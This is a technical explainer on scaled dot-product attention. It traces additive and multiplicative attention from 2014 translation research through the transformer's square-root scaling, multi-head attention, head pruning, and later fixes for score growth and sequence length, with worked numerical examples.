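# Scaled dot-product attention

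## Additive and dot-product attention before the transformer, 2014 to early 2017

Scaled dot-product attention computes, for each position in a sequence, a weighted average of information from other positions. It is the central operation of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) named the operation and gave it its present form, but machine translation researchers had developed most of its parts between 2014 and early 2017. During those years, they had two competing ways of computing the weights.

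### Basic terms

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them component by component and adds up the results. For example, the dot product of (1, 2) and (3, −1) is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. The dot product is large when two long vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions, so it can measure how well two vectors match.

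Attention uses three kinds of vector. A query encodes the information needed at a position, a key encodes what a query can match at a position, and a value holds the information that position passes on. A scoring function compares one query with every key to produce one score per key. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights by exponentiating each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) includes a short proof that this output always stays within the region spanned by the values, so attention cannot extrapolate beyond them.

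Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps using the gradient, which lists how much the error changes with each parameter. Every operation in attention is smooth, so the gradient passes back through the softmax and into the scoring function. The network therefore learns how to assign attention weights from the same translation error that trains the rest of it, without labels for which source word corresponds to which target word.

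The experiments below use BLEU, which scores a machine translation by how many short word sequences it shares with human reference translations. Scores run from 0 to 100 (0 to 1 in some papers), and higher is better.

### The fixed-length vector and additive attention

A typical neural translation system in 2014 had two recurrent networks, which read or write one word at a time and carry a state vector from each step to the next. The encoder compressed the source sentence into a single vector of fixed length, and the decoder produced the translation from that vector. A sixty-word sentence therefore had to fit into the same number of components as a six-word one. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was why quality fell on long sentences. They instead kept one vector per source word and had the decoder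 compute a new summary of those vectors for each word it produced.

Their encoder runs one recurrent network from left to right and another from right to left. Joining the two states at word $j$ gives a vector $h_j$ that covers the word and its surroundings. Just before the decoder produces target word $i$, its state $s_{i-1}$ acts as the query. The score for source word $j$ comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer:

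$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$$

The learned matrices $W$ and $U$ bring query and key to a common width. The tanh function squashes each component of their sum into the range from −1 to 1, and the learned vector $v$ combines the components into one number. Query and key meet in a sum, hence the name additive attention. The softmax and the weighted sum follow:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

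The decoder uses $c_i$ to choose the next word. In these formulas, the same $h_j$ supplies both the key and the value, which the transformer later separated.

Bahdanau and his co-authors tested this on English-to-French translation, with 348 million words of parallel text and a vocabulary of 30,000 words per language. They trained each model twice, once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50, for about five days each time. On 3,003 test sentences, the 50-word model with attention scored 26.75 BLEU, compared with 17.82 for the 50-word model without it. The attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, which also beat the 50-word model without attention. That model's scores fell steeply on longer sentences, while the 50-word attention model's scores held steady even at 50 words and more.

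With longer training, the attention model reached 28.45, still below the 33.30 of Moses, a conventional system that translates phrase by phrase. On sentences with no out-of-vocabulary words, the attention model scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.15 to 35.63. Attention was not the only difference between the attention model and the plain model, because the attention model read its input in both directions with 1,000 units each way, while the plain model had a single encoder of 1,000 units.

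The scoring network has to run once for every pair of source and target words. Most sentences in translation have only 15 to 40 words, but Bahdanau and colleagues noted that this requirement could limit the method in other tasks. They saved some work by computing $U h_j$ once per source word in advance. The tanh still has to be evaluated for every pair, because it acts on the sum of query and key.

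### Dot products as scores

Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, asked whether a simpler score would do. With $h_t$ for the decoder's state and $\bar{h}_s$ for the state at source word $s$, they considered three functions that compare the two:

- dot: $h_t^\top \bar{h}_s$
- general: $h_t^\top W \bar{h}_s$
- concat: $v^\top \tanh(W[h_t; \bar{h}_s])$

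The dot score has no parameters of its own. The general score puts a learned matrix between the two vectors, which is the same as transforming one of them and then taking a dot product. Both are therefore dot-product attention, also called multiplicative attention. The concat score is equivalent to additive attention, because concatenating two vectors and multiplying by one matrix gives the same result as multiplying each vector by its own matrix and adding.

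They trained four-layer recurrent networks on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. With attention over the whole source sentence, dot scored 18.6 BLEU and general scored 17.3. Both models had a perplexity of 6.1, so the gap in BLEU is weak evidence of a real difference between the scoring functions. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the correct next word, and lower is better. In a second design, the model first predicted a position in the source sentence and then attended only to a window of ten words on either side of it. General did better in this design, scoring 19.0 to dot's 18.0.

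The paper reports no BLEU score for concat, only perplexities of 6.7 to 7.1, which are worse than nearly all the alternatives. A likely reason, which Luong and colleagues suggested in a footnote, is that they had simplified the matrix by fixing the part that acts on the source state to the identity. The source state therefore entered the tanh untransformed, whereas Bahdanau's corresponding matrix, $U$, was learned. Luong and colleagues lacked the computing budget to run every combination, but they still wrote elsewhere in the paper that the alternatives to concat had proved better. This was a weak test of additive attention, and whether it performed better or worse than dot-product attention remained an open question for two more years.

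### The 2017 comparison by width

*Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, published in March 2017 by Britz, Goldie, Luong and a colleague at Google Brain, reported a fairer trial. The team used more than 250,000 GPU hours to vary the parts of a recurrent translation model one at a time. The training data were again 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. The baseline had a bidirectional encoder, a two-layer decoder and recurrent units of width 512. The team trained each setting four times from different random starting points, for at most 2.5 million steps per run, and reported the mean and standard deviation. Readers can therefore distinguish a difference between methods from chance variation between runs, which the 2015 figures did not allow.

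Both scoring functions had learned matrices on both sides this time:

$$\text{additive: } v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_j + W_2 s_i) \qquad\quad \text{multiplicative: } (W_1 h_j)^\top (W_2 s_i)$$

The width of the transformed vectors, which corresponds to the transformer's key dimension, ranged from 128 to 1024. The validation BLEU scores were as follows.

| Attention width | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|
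| 128 | 22.03 ± 0.08 | 22.23 ± 0.11 |
| 256 | 22.33 ± 0.28 | 22.33 ± 0.04 |
| 512 | 21.78 ± 0.05 | 22.47 ± 0.27 |
| 1024 | 18.22 ± 0.03 | 22.10 ± 0.18 |

(The original labels the last additive row 1028, evidently a misprint.)

Britz and colleagues concluded that additive attention "slightly but consistently" outperformed multiplicative attention and that width had little effect. Width did have little effect on additive attention, whose four means lie within 0.37 points of each other. But multiplicative attention scored more than three and a half points lower at width 1024 than at 512, and with a standard deviation of 0.03, all four runs at 1024 must have had similarly low scores. "Consistently" also overstates the result, since the two methods tied at 256. They differ little at the two smaller widths, so the case for additive attention rests on a modest lead at 512 and a very large one at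 1024.

The paper does not explain the drop. Its multiplicative score had no scale factor, so at width 1024 each score was a sum of 1,024 products and could grow large. Vaswani and colleagues, who cited the result a few months later, took this to be the cause and divided the scores by the square root of the key dimension. Their explanation is plausible, but the 2017 runs cannot confirm it, because none of them included a scaled version and every width used the same fixed learning rate (the size of the training steps), which may have suited the widest model badly.

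The same experiment also tested whether attention helps at all. Britz and colleagues trained two versions of their baseline without it. One passed the encoder's last state to the decoder only at the start and scored 9.98, while the other supplied a single encoder summary at every step and scored 11.57. The encoder was the same throughout, so a smaller network cannot explain the loss of around ten points. They were less sure why attention helps so much. Models with attention showed much larger gradient updates to the decoder's states during training, and they suggested that attention might work mainly as a shortcut for gradients, which makes the network easier to train, and less as the memory of the source sentence that Bahdanau had in mind.

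For their final system they chose additive attention of width 512. On quality alone that was the sensible choice in early 2017.

### Speed and memory

Vaswani and colleagues chose dot-product attention over additive attention because they found it "much faster and more space-efficient in practice", though they judged the two similar in theoretical complexity. With 1,000 queries and 1,000 keys of width 64, already projected by the learned matrices, additive attention adds each query to each key to get a million sums of 64 components. It then evaluates 64 million tanh functions and combines the results with $v$. Dot-product attention needs 64 million multiplications and as many additions, which can all be done as one matrix multiplication of the queries by the transposed keys. Both counts grow with the number of queries times the number of keys times the width, and theoretical complexity measures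 only that growth.

A straightforward implementation of additive attention also uses more memory. It stores all 64 million intermediate numbers before adding them up, which takes 128 megabytes at two bytes each, and training normally has to keep them for the gradient. The matrix multiplication in dot-product attention adds up the products as it computes them and stores only the million scores, which take 2 megabytes.

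The speed gap comes from how GPUs are built. Most of a modern GPU's arithmetic power comes from tensor cores, which are circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, an A100 GPU peaks at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, the 64 million multiply-adds in the example would take less than half a microsecond. Functions such as tanh and the exponential normally run on separate circuits, which Hu (2026) calls special-function units in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*. Chip designers have not increased the speed of these units as quickly as that of tensor cores.

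On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, a block of 256 queries and 128 keys at width 128 needs 2,048 clock cycles for the two matrix multiplications in attention and another 2,048 for its 32,768 exponentials, according to *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026). That is 4,096 multiply-adds per cycle but only 16 exponentials. If a tanh takes about as long as an exponential, the 64 million tanh evaluations in the example take 256 times as long as the 64 million multiply-adds that replace them. Both methods also need a million exponentials for the softmax and a second matrix multiplication to average the values, so additive attention as a whole takes closer to 40 times as long.

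These ratios are idealised and overstate the advantage dot products had in 2017. The P100 GPUs on which Vaswani and colleagues trained had no tensor cores, so dot products' advantage came from well-tuned matrix multiplication code and from moving less data. The tanh can also be made faster. Hu replaced it with a short polynomial in a kind of attention that applies one tanh to each score, and whole training steps ran 2.9% faster. Additive attention needs one tanh per component for each score, which is 64 times as many in the example.

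Timings of the older designs are scarce. Ekle and Das (2025), in *Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation Using Recurrent Neural Networks and Transfer Learning*, ran Luong's three functions in a recurrent English-to-Igbo translator, with about 12,000 sentence pairs and Tesla K80 GPUs. One pass through the data took about 4 minutes with concat, 3.8 with general and 2 with dot. Their BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.358, 0.315 and 0.360 respectively. Concat and general did best on a larger English–French set, so the test is weak evidence about quality. General was nearly as slow as concat even though its score has no tanh, so avoiding the tanh was evidently not enough to make attention fast in this program.

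A recurrent decoder also cannot get the full speed of dot-product attention, which requires computing all the queries at once. Each of its queries depends on the state before it, so it must compute the scores row by row instead of in one large matrix multiplication.

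## The 2017 definition: the square-root scaling and multiple heads

The transformer has no recurrent network, so during training each layer can compute all its queries at once. Vaswani and colleagues therefore wrote the operation for whole matrices of queries, keys and values. According to their contribution note, Noam Shazeer proposed both scaled dot-product attention and multi-head attention.

### The formula

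$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

With $n$ queries and $m$ keys, the matrices have these shapes:

- $Q$ is $n \times d_k$, with one query per row.
- $K$ is $m \times d_k$, with one key per row.
- $V$ is $m \times d_v$, with one value per row.
- $QK^\top$ is $n \times m$, with one score for every pair of query and key.
- The output is $n \times d_v$, with one averaged value per query.

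The entry of $QK^\top$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of query $i$ and key $j$. The scale factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ multiplies every entry. The softmax then acts on each row separately, so every query has its own $m$ weights. Multiplying by $V$ gives each query an average of the values, weighted by its own weights. Queries and keys must have the same width for the dot product to be defined, but values can have a different one.

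In self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, so $n = m$. The layer computes them by multiplying each token's vector by three learned matrices. The 2017 translation model uses self-attention in both its encoder and its decoder. It also has layers in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder, as in Bahdanau's recurrent model.

In training, the decoder receives the whole correct translation and predicts all its words in parallel. Without a restriction, its self-attention could copy each word from a later position instead of learning to predict it. Vaswani and colleagues prevented this by shifting the decoder's input by one position and masking the scores, which means setting every score between a query and a later key to minus infinity before the softmax. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, those keys get a weight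 of zero. If the weights were set to zero after the softmax instead, the remaining weights would sum to less than one, and the forbidden scores would still influence them through the total by which the softmax divides.

### A worked example

Take $d_k = 4$, the query (1, 1, 1, 1), and three keys with values of width 2.

| Key | Value | Dot product | Scaled score | Weight | Weight without scaling |
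|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.755, 0.335). Without scaling it would be (0.883, 0.133), which is closer to the first value, (1, 0). Scaling keeps the ranking of the keys by weight but spreads the weight more evenly among them.

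If the query were at the second position of a decoder, the mask would replace the third score with minus infinity. The weights would be 0.731, 0.269 and 0, and the output would be (0.731, 0.269).

### Why divide by the square root

The argument for the scale factor starts from how large dot products tend to be. Suppose that the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product $q_i k_i$ then has mean 0, and its variance is $E[q_i^2]\,E[k_i^2] = 1$. The variances of independent terms add up, so

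$$\mathrm{Var}(q \cdot k) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_k} \mathrm{Var}(q_i k_i) = d_k.$$

The standard deviation is $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 8 at width 64 and 32 at width 1024. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings it back to 1 at every width.

Large scores are a problem because of the softmax's derivative. If $s_j$ is the score of key $j$ and $p_i$ the weight of key $i$, then

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j} = p_i(\delta_{ij} - p_j),$$

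where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. With only two keys, the weights depend only on the gap between the two scores, and the derivative of the first weight with respect to that gap is $p(1-p)$. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the weights are equal and approaches zero as either weight approaches one. This is saturation: nearly all the weight is on one key, and small changes in the scores hardly alter it.

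At $d_k = 64$, the gap between two independent scores has variance 128 and a standard deviation of about 11.3. With a gap of that size, the larger weight is 0.99999 and the derivative is about 0.00001. Scaling divides the gap by 8, to 1.41, which makes the larger weight 0.804 and the derivative 0.157. Scaling also multiplies the gradient that reaches the query and the keys by 1/8, but that gradient is still about 1,600 times as large as it would be without scaling. An unscaled network of this width would thus start training with most of its attention on arbitrary keys and very little gradient to change that. Dividing by $d_k$ instead of its square root would shrink the scores too much. The gap would fall to 0.18 and the weights would be 0.54 and 0.46, so the network would start out averaging almost uniformly.

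Vaswani and colleagues offered this explanation tentatively, writing "we suspect", and relied on the comparison by Britz and colleagues for evidence. The 2017 paper's table of model variations has no run without the scaling factor, so the paper doesn't measure the benefit of scaling.

The independence assumption also describes an untrained network, whose matrices are still random, but training makes queries similar to the keys they should match. In the worked example, the first key equals the query, and their dot product is $d_k = 4$, twice the standard deviation under the independence assumption. At width 64, a query and an identical key with components of variance 1 would have a dot product of around 64, which is still 8 after scaling. Trained heads can therefore saturate despite the scale factor, which is sometimes useful. Vaswani and colleagues showed the weights of two heads in the fifth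 encoder layer that apparently link "its" to its referent, and noted that the weights for this word are very sharp. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, accordingly presents saturation as a danger early in training.

The factor also doesn't change which functions attention can compute. Dividing the learned query matrix by 8 gives the same attention weights as dividing the scores by 8, so a network without the factor could in principle learn to compensate. The factor does change where training starts and how strongly each training step alters the scores. Its importance therefore depends on the initial size of the matrix entries and the training method, as well as the width.

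### Several heads

The transformer runs several attention operations in parallel in each layer. Each of them, called a head, has its own learned matrices:

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \mathrm{Attention}(QW_i^Q,\; KW_i^K,\; VW_i^V)$$

$$\mathrm{MultiHead}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{Concat}(\mathrm{head}_1, \ldots, \mathrm{head}_h)\,W^O$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stand for the full-width inputs, before the projections. The standard 2017 model has vectors of width 512 and eight heads with $d_k = d_v = 64$. Each projection matrix $W_i^Q$, $W_i^K$ and $W_i^V$ is 512 × 64. Concatenating the eight outputs of width 64 gives a vector of width 512, and the 512 × 512 matrix $W^O$ mixes the outputs.

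Eight heads of width 64 take about as much computation as one head of width 512. The eight query matrices, placed side by side, form one 512 × 512 matrix, the same size as the query matrix of a single wide head, and the same is true for keys and values. The dot products also take the same number of multiplications, since eight tables of scores with 64 multiplications per score require as many as one table with 512 per score. Only the softmax takes more computation, because it is applied to eight tables instead of one.

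Multiple heads help because they give each position more than one set of weights. In "man bites dog", the output for "bites" may require information about both nouns. One head can give each noun a weight of 0.5, but its output is then the average of the two values. If the values encoded only the words themselves, "dog bites man" would produce the same average. Two heads can distinguish the sentences if one puts its weight on the preceding word and the other on the following word, because concatenation keeps their outputs separate. Vaswani and colleagues described the loss from averaging as "reduced effective resolution" and introduced multiple heads to counteract it.

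"Attention Is All You Need" compared different numbers of heads on a development set for English-to-German translation. It narrowed each head as the number of heads rose, to keep computation constant.

| Heads | Width of each head | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 5.29 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 128 | 5.00 | 25.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 16 | 32 | 4.91 | 25.8 |
| 32 | 16 | 5.01 | 25.4 |

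A single head clearly performed worst. The other differences are small, and the paper gives one figure per setting with no measure of chance variation. In the recurrent models of Britz and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs reached 0.28 BLEU, so the gap between 4 and 8 heads could be partly chance. *SAS* (2025) reports a similar curve for a language model of width 768. Perplexity was 6.08 with one head, fell to 5.82 with twelve heads of width 64, and rose again as the number of heads increased towards 96.

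Because the number of heads and their width change together, neither experiment isolates the effect of either. Vaswani and colleagues did vary the key dimension alone, with eight heads and values of width 64 throughout. BLEU fell from 25.8 at $d_k = 64$ to 25.4 at 32 and 25.1 at 16. They inferred that judging how well a query matches a key is not easy, and that a more sophisticated function than the dot product might help. The smaller keys also reduced the model from 65 to 58 million parameters, which may explain some of the loss.

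Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, gave a mathematical reason why narrow heads lose quality. The $n \times n$ table of scores is computed from vectors with only $d_k$ components, so its rows cannot all be linearly independent when $n$ exceeds $d_k$. They proved that a head at least as wide as the sequence is long can produce any table of positive attention weights, provided that the token vectors are linearly independent. If the head is narrower, then for some inputs there are tables that no query and key matrices can produce. Today's language models process sequences far longer than their heads are wide. However, the theorem only concerns what a head can represent for a single sequence, and useful attention patterns may be much simpler than arbitrary tables.

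Their experiments varied the number of heads and the width of each head separately. They used variants of BERT, a 2018 transformer trained to fill in missing words, and measured F1 on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a paragraph. In a model of width 512 with heads of width 128, going from 8 to 32 heads raised F1 from 89.6 to 90.95. With the number fixed at eight, widening the heads from 32 to 256 raised F1 from 88.5 to 90.3. Both changes added parameters, so size alone could explain part of the gains. In a comparison at similar size, the model with 32 heads of width 128 had 319 million parameters and scored 90.95, while a standard model with 32 heads of width 32 had 336 million and scored 90.45. Head width therefore seems to matter apart from model size, though the two models also differed in the width of their token vectors.

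### Removing heads after training

Two studies from May 2019 found that trained models can do without many of their heads. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) took a trained English-to-Russian translation model with 48 encoder heads, multiplied each head's output by a gate that could close to zero, and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 BLEU. Heads with recognisable functions tended to be removed last. Some of these put most of their weight on a neighbouring word, and others linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object.

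In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from trained models without retraining them. Their English-to-French translator had 96 encoder self-attention heads, and removing a single one changed BLEU significantly in only eight cases, half of them for the better. The other 88 may still matter together, since one head may compensate for the loss of another. When they removed heads from the whole model in order of estimated importance, they could take out about 20% from the translator and 40% from BERT before quality fell noticeably. The attention from decoder to encoder was the most sensitive part. Reducing its last layer to its single best head lowered the model's BLEU score of 36 by 13.6 points.

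Heads that a finished model can do without may still have helped during training. Voita and colleagues pruned one translation model from 144 heads across encoder and decoder to 26, which lowered its BLEU score from 29.6 to 28.90. A model with the same 26 heads trained from scratch reached only 28.41. Michel and colleagues found that a small translation model's heads were about equally important during the first two passes through the data, and that a group of dispensable heads formed later. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) derives a similar sequence in a simplified mathematical model, where all heads first learn the average signal and individual heads then specialise in stages. Surplus heads keep adding noise in that model because softmax weights always sum to one, so a head cannot give every token a weight of zero.

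In larger language models, how many heads can be removed without much loss of accuracy depends strongly on the test. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, examined 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On average, they could zero about 12% of heads and keep accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, within 1% of the original. They chose the heads separately for each input, mostly by how small their outputs were, so the result does not mean that 12% could be removed permanently. Accuracy on mathematics problems is more sensitive to removing heads. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), masking 50 random heads of Llama 3.1 8B, about 5% of the total, cut average accuracy on such problems in four languages from 60.7% to 42.0%. Masking 50 heads that retrieve information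 from earlier in the text cut it to 13.1%.

A head that is redundant for one purpose can also matter for another. Chowdhury (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, zeroed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, an older language model, after selecting them as redundant on a benchmark of Wikipedia text. Perplexity on that benchmark improved by 0.92, but the model reproduced 91.5% fewer known training passages word for word.

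## How the scaling held up in later training runs, 2018 to 2026

The 2017 argument for dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ applied to an untrained network, and Vaswani and colleagues never tested the factor on its own. As networks grew and processed longer texts, researchers first questioned whether another power of the key dimension would work better than the square root. They then found that attention scores can grow out of control during training, and later that the best factor may depend on sequence length.

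### Dividing by the key dimension itself

For independent queries and keys, a typical dot product grows only like $\sqrt{d_k}$. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, pointed out that training ends this independence. If a query and a key are correlated, the products $q_i k_i$ have an average $c$ that isn't zero, and

$$q \cdot k = \sum_{i=1}^{d_k} q_i k_i \approx c\,d_k.$$

With $c = 0.5$, the dot product is about 32 at width 64 and 512 at width 1024. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ gives scores of 4 and 32/2 = 16, so wider heads get larger scores. Dividing by $d_k$, the proposed alternative, gives 0.5 at both widths. The drawback is that attention is almost uniform at the start of training, as described earlier.

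"Tensor Programs V" proposed scaling the dot products by $1/d_k$ instead of $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, so that settings such as the learning rate could be tuned on a small model and reused on a wide one. With a suitable constant, the two rules match at any single key dimension; for example, $8/d_k$ equals $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ when $d_k = 64$. They differ only when the key dimension changes. Many model families keep their heads at a width of 64 or 128 and add more heads as they grow, so switching rules within such a family only multiplies the scores by a constant.

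Yang and colleagues measured how much attention scores changed over the first four training steps. The change grew with model width under standard settings and stayed bounded under theirs. They also tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which reached a validation loss of 1.98. A rerun with GPT-3's original settings reached 2.03. But their method also changes the initial weights and learning rates, and the rerun mistakenly handled word positions differently, so neither result isolates the effect of dividing by $d_k$.

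In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed only the scaling factor. Dividing by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$ slightly lowered the loss of their smallest model and raised that of their largest. This is only weak evidence against the theory. They added heads as their models grew and, at least in their experiments on width, kept $d_k$ the same, so the test provides little evidence about how the factor should change with $d_k$.

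Google's T5 language model (2019) has no scale factor in its attention formula, but its initial query weights are smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{d_k}$, which gives the same scores at the start. Whether training stays the same after that depends on the learning rate. According to a lemma in *Tensor Programs V*, moving a factor into the initial weights does not change training under Adam, the most common training method, if the learning rate of those weights shrinks by the same factor.

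### Growth of scores during training

Both rules also assume that query and key components have a typical size of 1. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) gives the more general divisor $\sqrt{d_k}\,s_Q s_K$, where $s_Q$ and $s_K$ are the typical sizes of query and key components. The 2017 formula is the special case in which both are 1. If training triples both sizes, the scores become nine times as large, and a fixed factor does not correct for this.

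In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) trained models that treat patches of an image as tokens. At around 8 billion parameters, the loss diverged after a few thousand steps because extremely large attention scores had saturated the softmax. They fixed this by applying a form of layer normalization to each query and key before the dot product. This normalization divides a vector by the root mean square of its components, which gives them a typical size of 1. They still divided the dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

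The normalization restores the component size that the 2017 derivation assumed, and it also limits the scores. A normalized vector of width 128, the head width of the 22-billion-parameter model, has length $\sqrt{128}$, so the dot product of two such vectors is at most 128 and the scaled score at most 11.3. Learned multipliers after the normalization can raise this limit, but the scores no longer grow automatically with the query and key matrices.

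Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the failure in much smaller models by raising the learning rate. Without query-key normalization, the larger the model, the lower the learning rate at which it diverged. Adding the normalization let a model of 1.2 billion parameters train at a rate of 0.3, a thousand times the lowest rate they tried. They also used the growth of attention scores in smaller models to forecast that a larger one would become unstable at a rate of 0.01, and a training run confirmed it.

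Their measurements suggest that scores grow because queries and keys get longer, without becoming more aligned. Dividing by $d_k$ corrects for the effect of alignment at larger widths but doesn't limit the length of the vectors, which explains why their experiments still needed normalization. The same pattern appears in *QUEST* (2026), where a vision model with standard attention crashed after about 20,000 steps as its queries, keys and largest scores all grew. The alternative proposed in that paper remained stable without normalizing both queries and keys, so stability may not require normalizing both.

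Query-key normalization began as a way to improve translation. Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, suspected that saturation kept heads from learning to spread their attention. They divided every query and key by its length, so that the dot product became the cosine of the angle between them, which lies between −1 and 1. These scores are too close together for a softmax to give one key among many a large weight. Even if one of 100 keys scores 1 and the others −1, its weight is only 0.07. They therefore multiplied the cosines by a learned number instead of dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$. This number started at $\log_2(L^2 - L)$, where $L$ is close to the longest sequence length in the training data. For 75 tokens, this is about 12.4.

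BLEU rose by an average of 0.93 over five language pairs with little training data. Much of this came from Galician to English, which had only 10,000 training examples and gained 2.20 points, while the other four pairs gained 0.61 on average. The new model and the baseline also normalized their other layers differently, so the gain may not be entirely due to the change in attention.

Another remedy is to cap the scores. Google's Gemma 2 (2024) replaced each score $s$ with $50\tanh(s/50)$, which turns 10 into 9.9 and 100 into 48.2. The cap stops scores from growing without limit, but the softmax can still saturate, since a key that scores 10 above its only competitor gets a weight of 0.99995. Gemma 3 (2025) replaced the cap with query-key normalization.

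Moonshot AI took a third approach with Kimi K2 (2025), a model with about a trillion parameters. After each training step, its method, QK-Clip, shrinks the query and key weights only in heads whose largest score exceeded 100, by enough to bring that score back to 100. In a standard attention head, a largest score of 400 would require halving both matrices. The attention formula stays the same.

### Sequence length

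The softmax divides by a sum over all keys, so weights also depend on how many keys there are. A key whose score is 5 above all the others gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1},$$

which is 0.60 among 100 keys and 0.015 among 10,000. To keep half of the weight, the key needs a lead of $\log(n-1)$, or 4.6 among 100 keys and 9.2 among 10,000. (Logarithms are natural unless marked otherwise.) The factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ corrects for the width of the vectors and has no effect on this dilution.

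*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) proposed multiplying the already scaled scores by $s \log n$, where $n$ is the number of keys and each head learns its own $s$. If $s$ is chosen so that the multiplier is 1 at 100 keys, it is 2 at 10,000. If the top key leads every other key by 5, its lead then becomes 10 and its weight is 0.69. With a lead of 4, its weight falls from 0.36 at 100 keys to 0.23 at 10,000. Nakanishi showed that as $n$ grows, the top key's weight approaches 1 if its lead over the runner-up exceeds $1/s$, which is 4.6 here, and approaches 0 if all scores lie within $1/s$ of each other.

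Nakanishi got the logarithm from an experiment in which a model of 162 million parameters, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, learned a separate multiplier for each number of keys. The learned values closely followed $a_1 \log n + a_2$. In longer training runs, Scalable-Softmax lowered the training loss by only about 0.008. It helped more on longer texts, where the loss stayed low up to about ten times the training length. After some training on question answering, the model with Scalable-Softmax could also find a seven-digit number in texts of that length, which the standard model could not do.

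For these tests, Nakanishi changed the model's encoding of word positions without retraining. The standard model then did worse even on short texts, so it was at a disadvantage partly because it tolerated that change poorly. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) independently found that Scalable-Softmax improved performance on longer texts with almost all the position encodings tested. The method is also easy to adopt. Multiplying the query by $s \log n$ has the same effect as multiplying its scores, so existing fused kernels still work, whereas replacements for the softmax need special implementations, as *TabICLv2* (2026) notes.

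Other researchers had proposed multipliers that grow like $\sqrt{\log n}$ or $(\log n)^2$. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, proved that the right rate depends on how the scores are distributed below the largest one. For one query, let $N_n(t)$ be the number of keys whose scores lie within $t$ of the top score, including the top key itself. They define

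$$\Lambda_n = \max_{t>0} \frac{\log N_n(t)}{t}.$$

If the multiplier grows more slowly than $\Lambda_n$, the difference between the two largest weights goes to zero, and if it grows faster, all the weight ends up on one key. To avoid both outcomes, it must grow at the same rate as $\Lambda_n$. In the example above, every other score is exactly 5 below the top score, so $\Lambda_n = \log n / 5$ and the multiplier should grow like $\log n$. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the top score's lead over a typical one would widen as $n$ grew, and a multiplier growing like $\sqrt{\log n}$ would be enough.

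The theorem holds however the scores arise, but only when there is no tie for the top score and only in the limit of very long sequences. Because it takes the scores as given, it can't be used to predict the right rate from a model's design or training data. It also doesn't prove that a model with the right rate makes better predictions.

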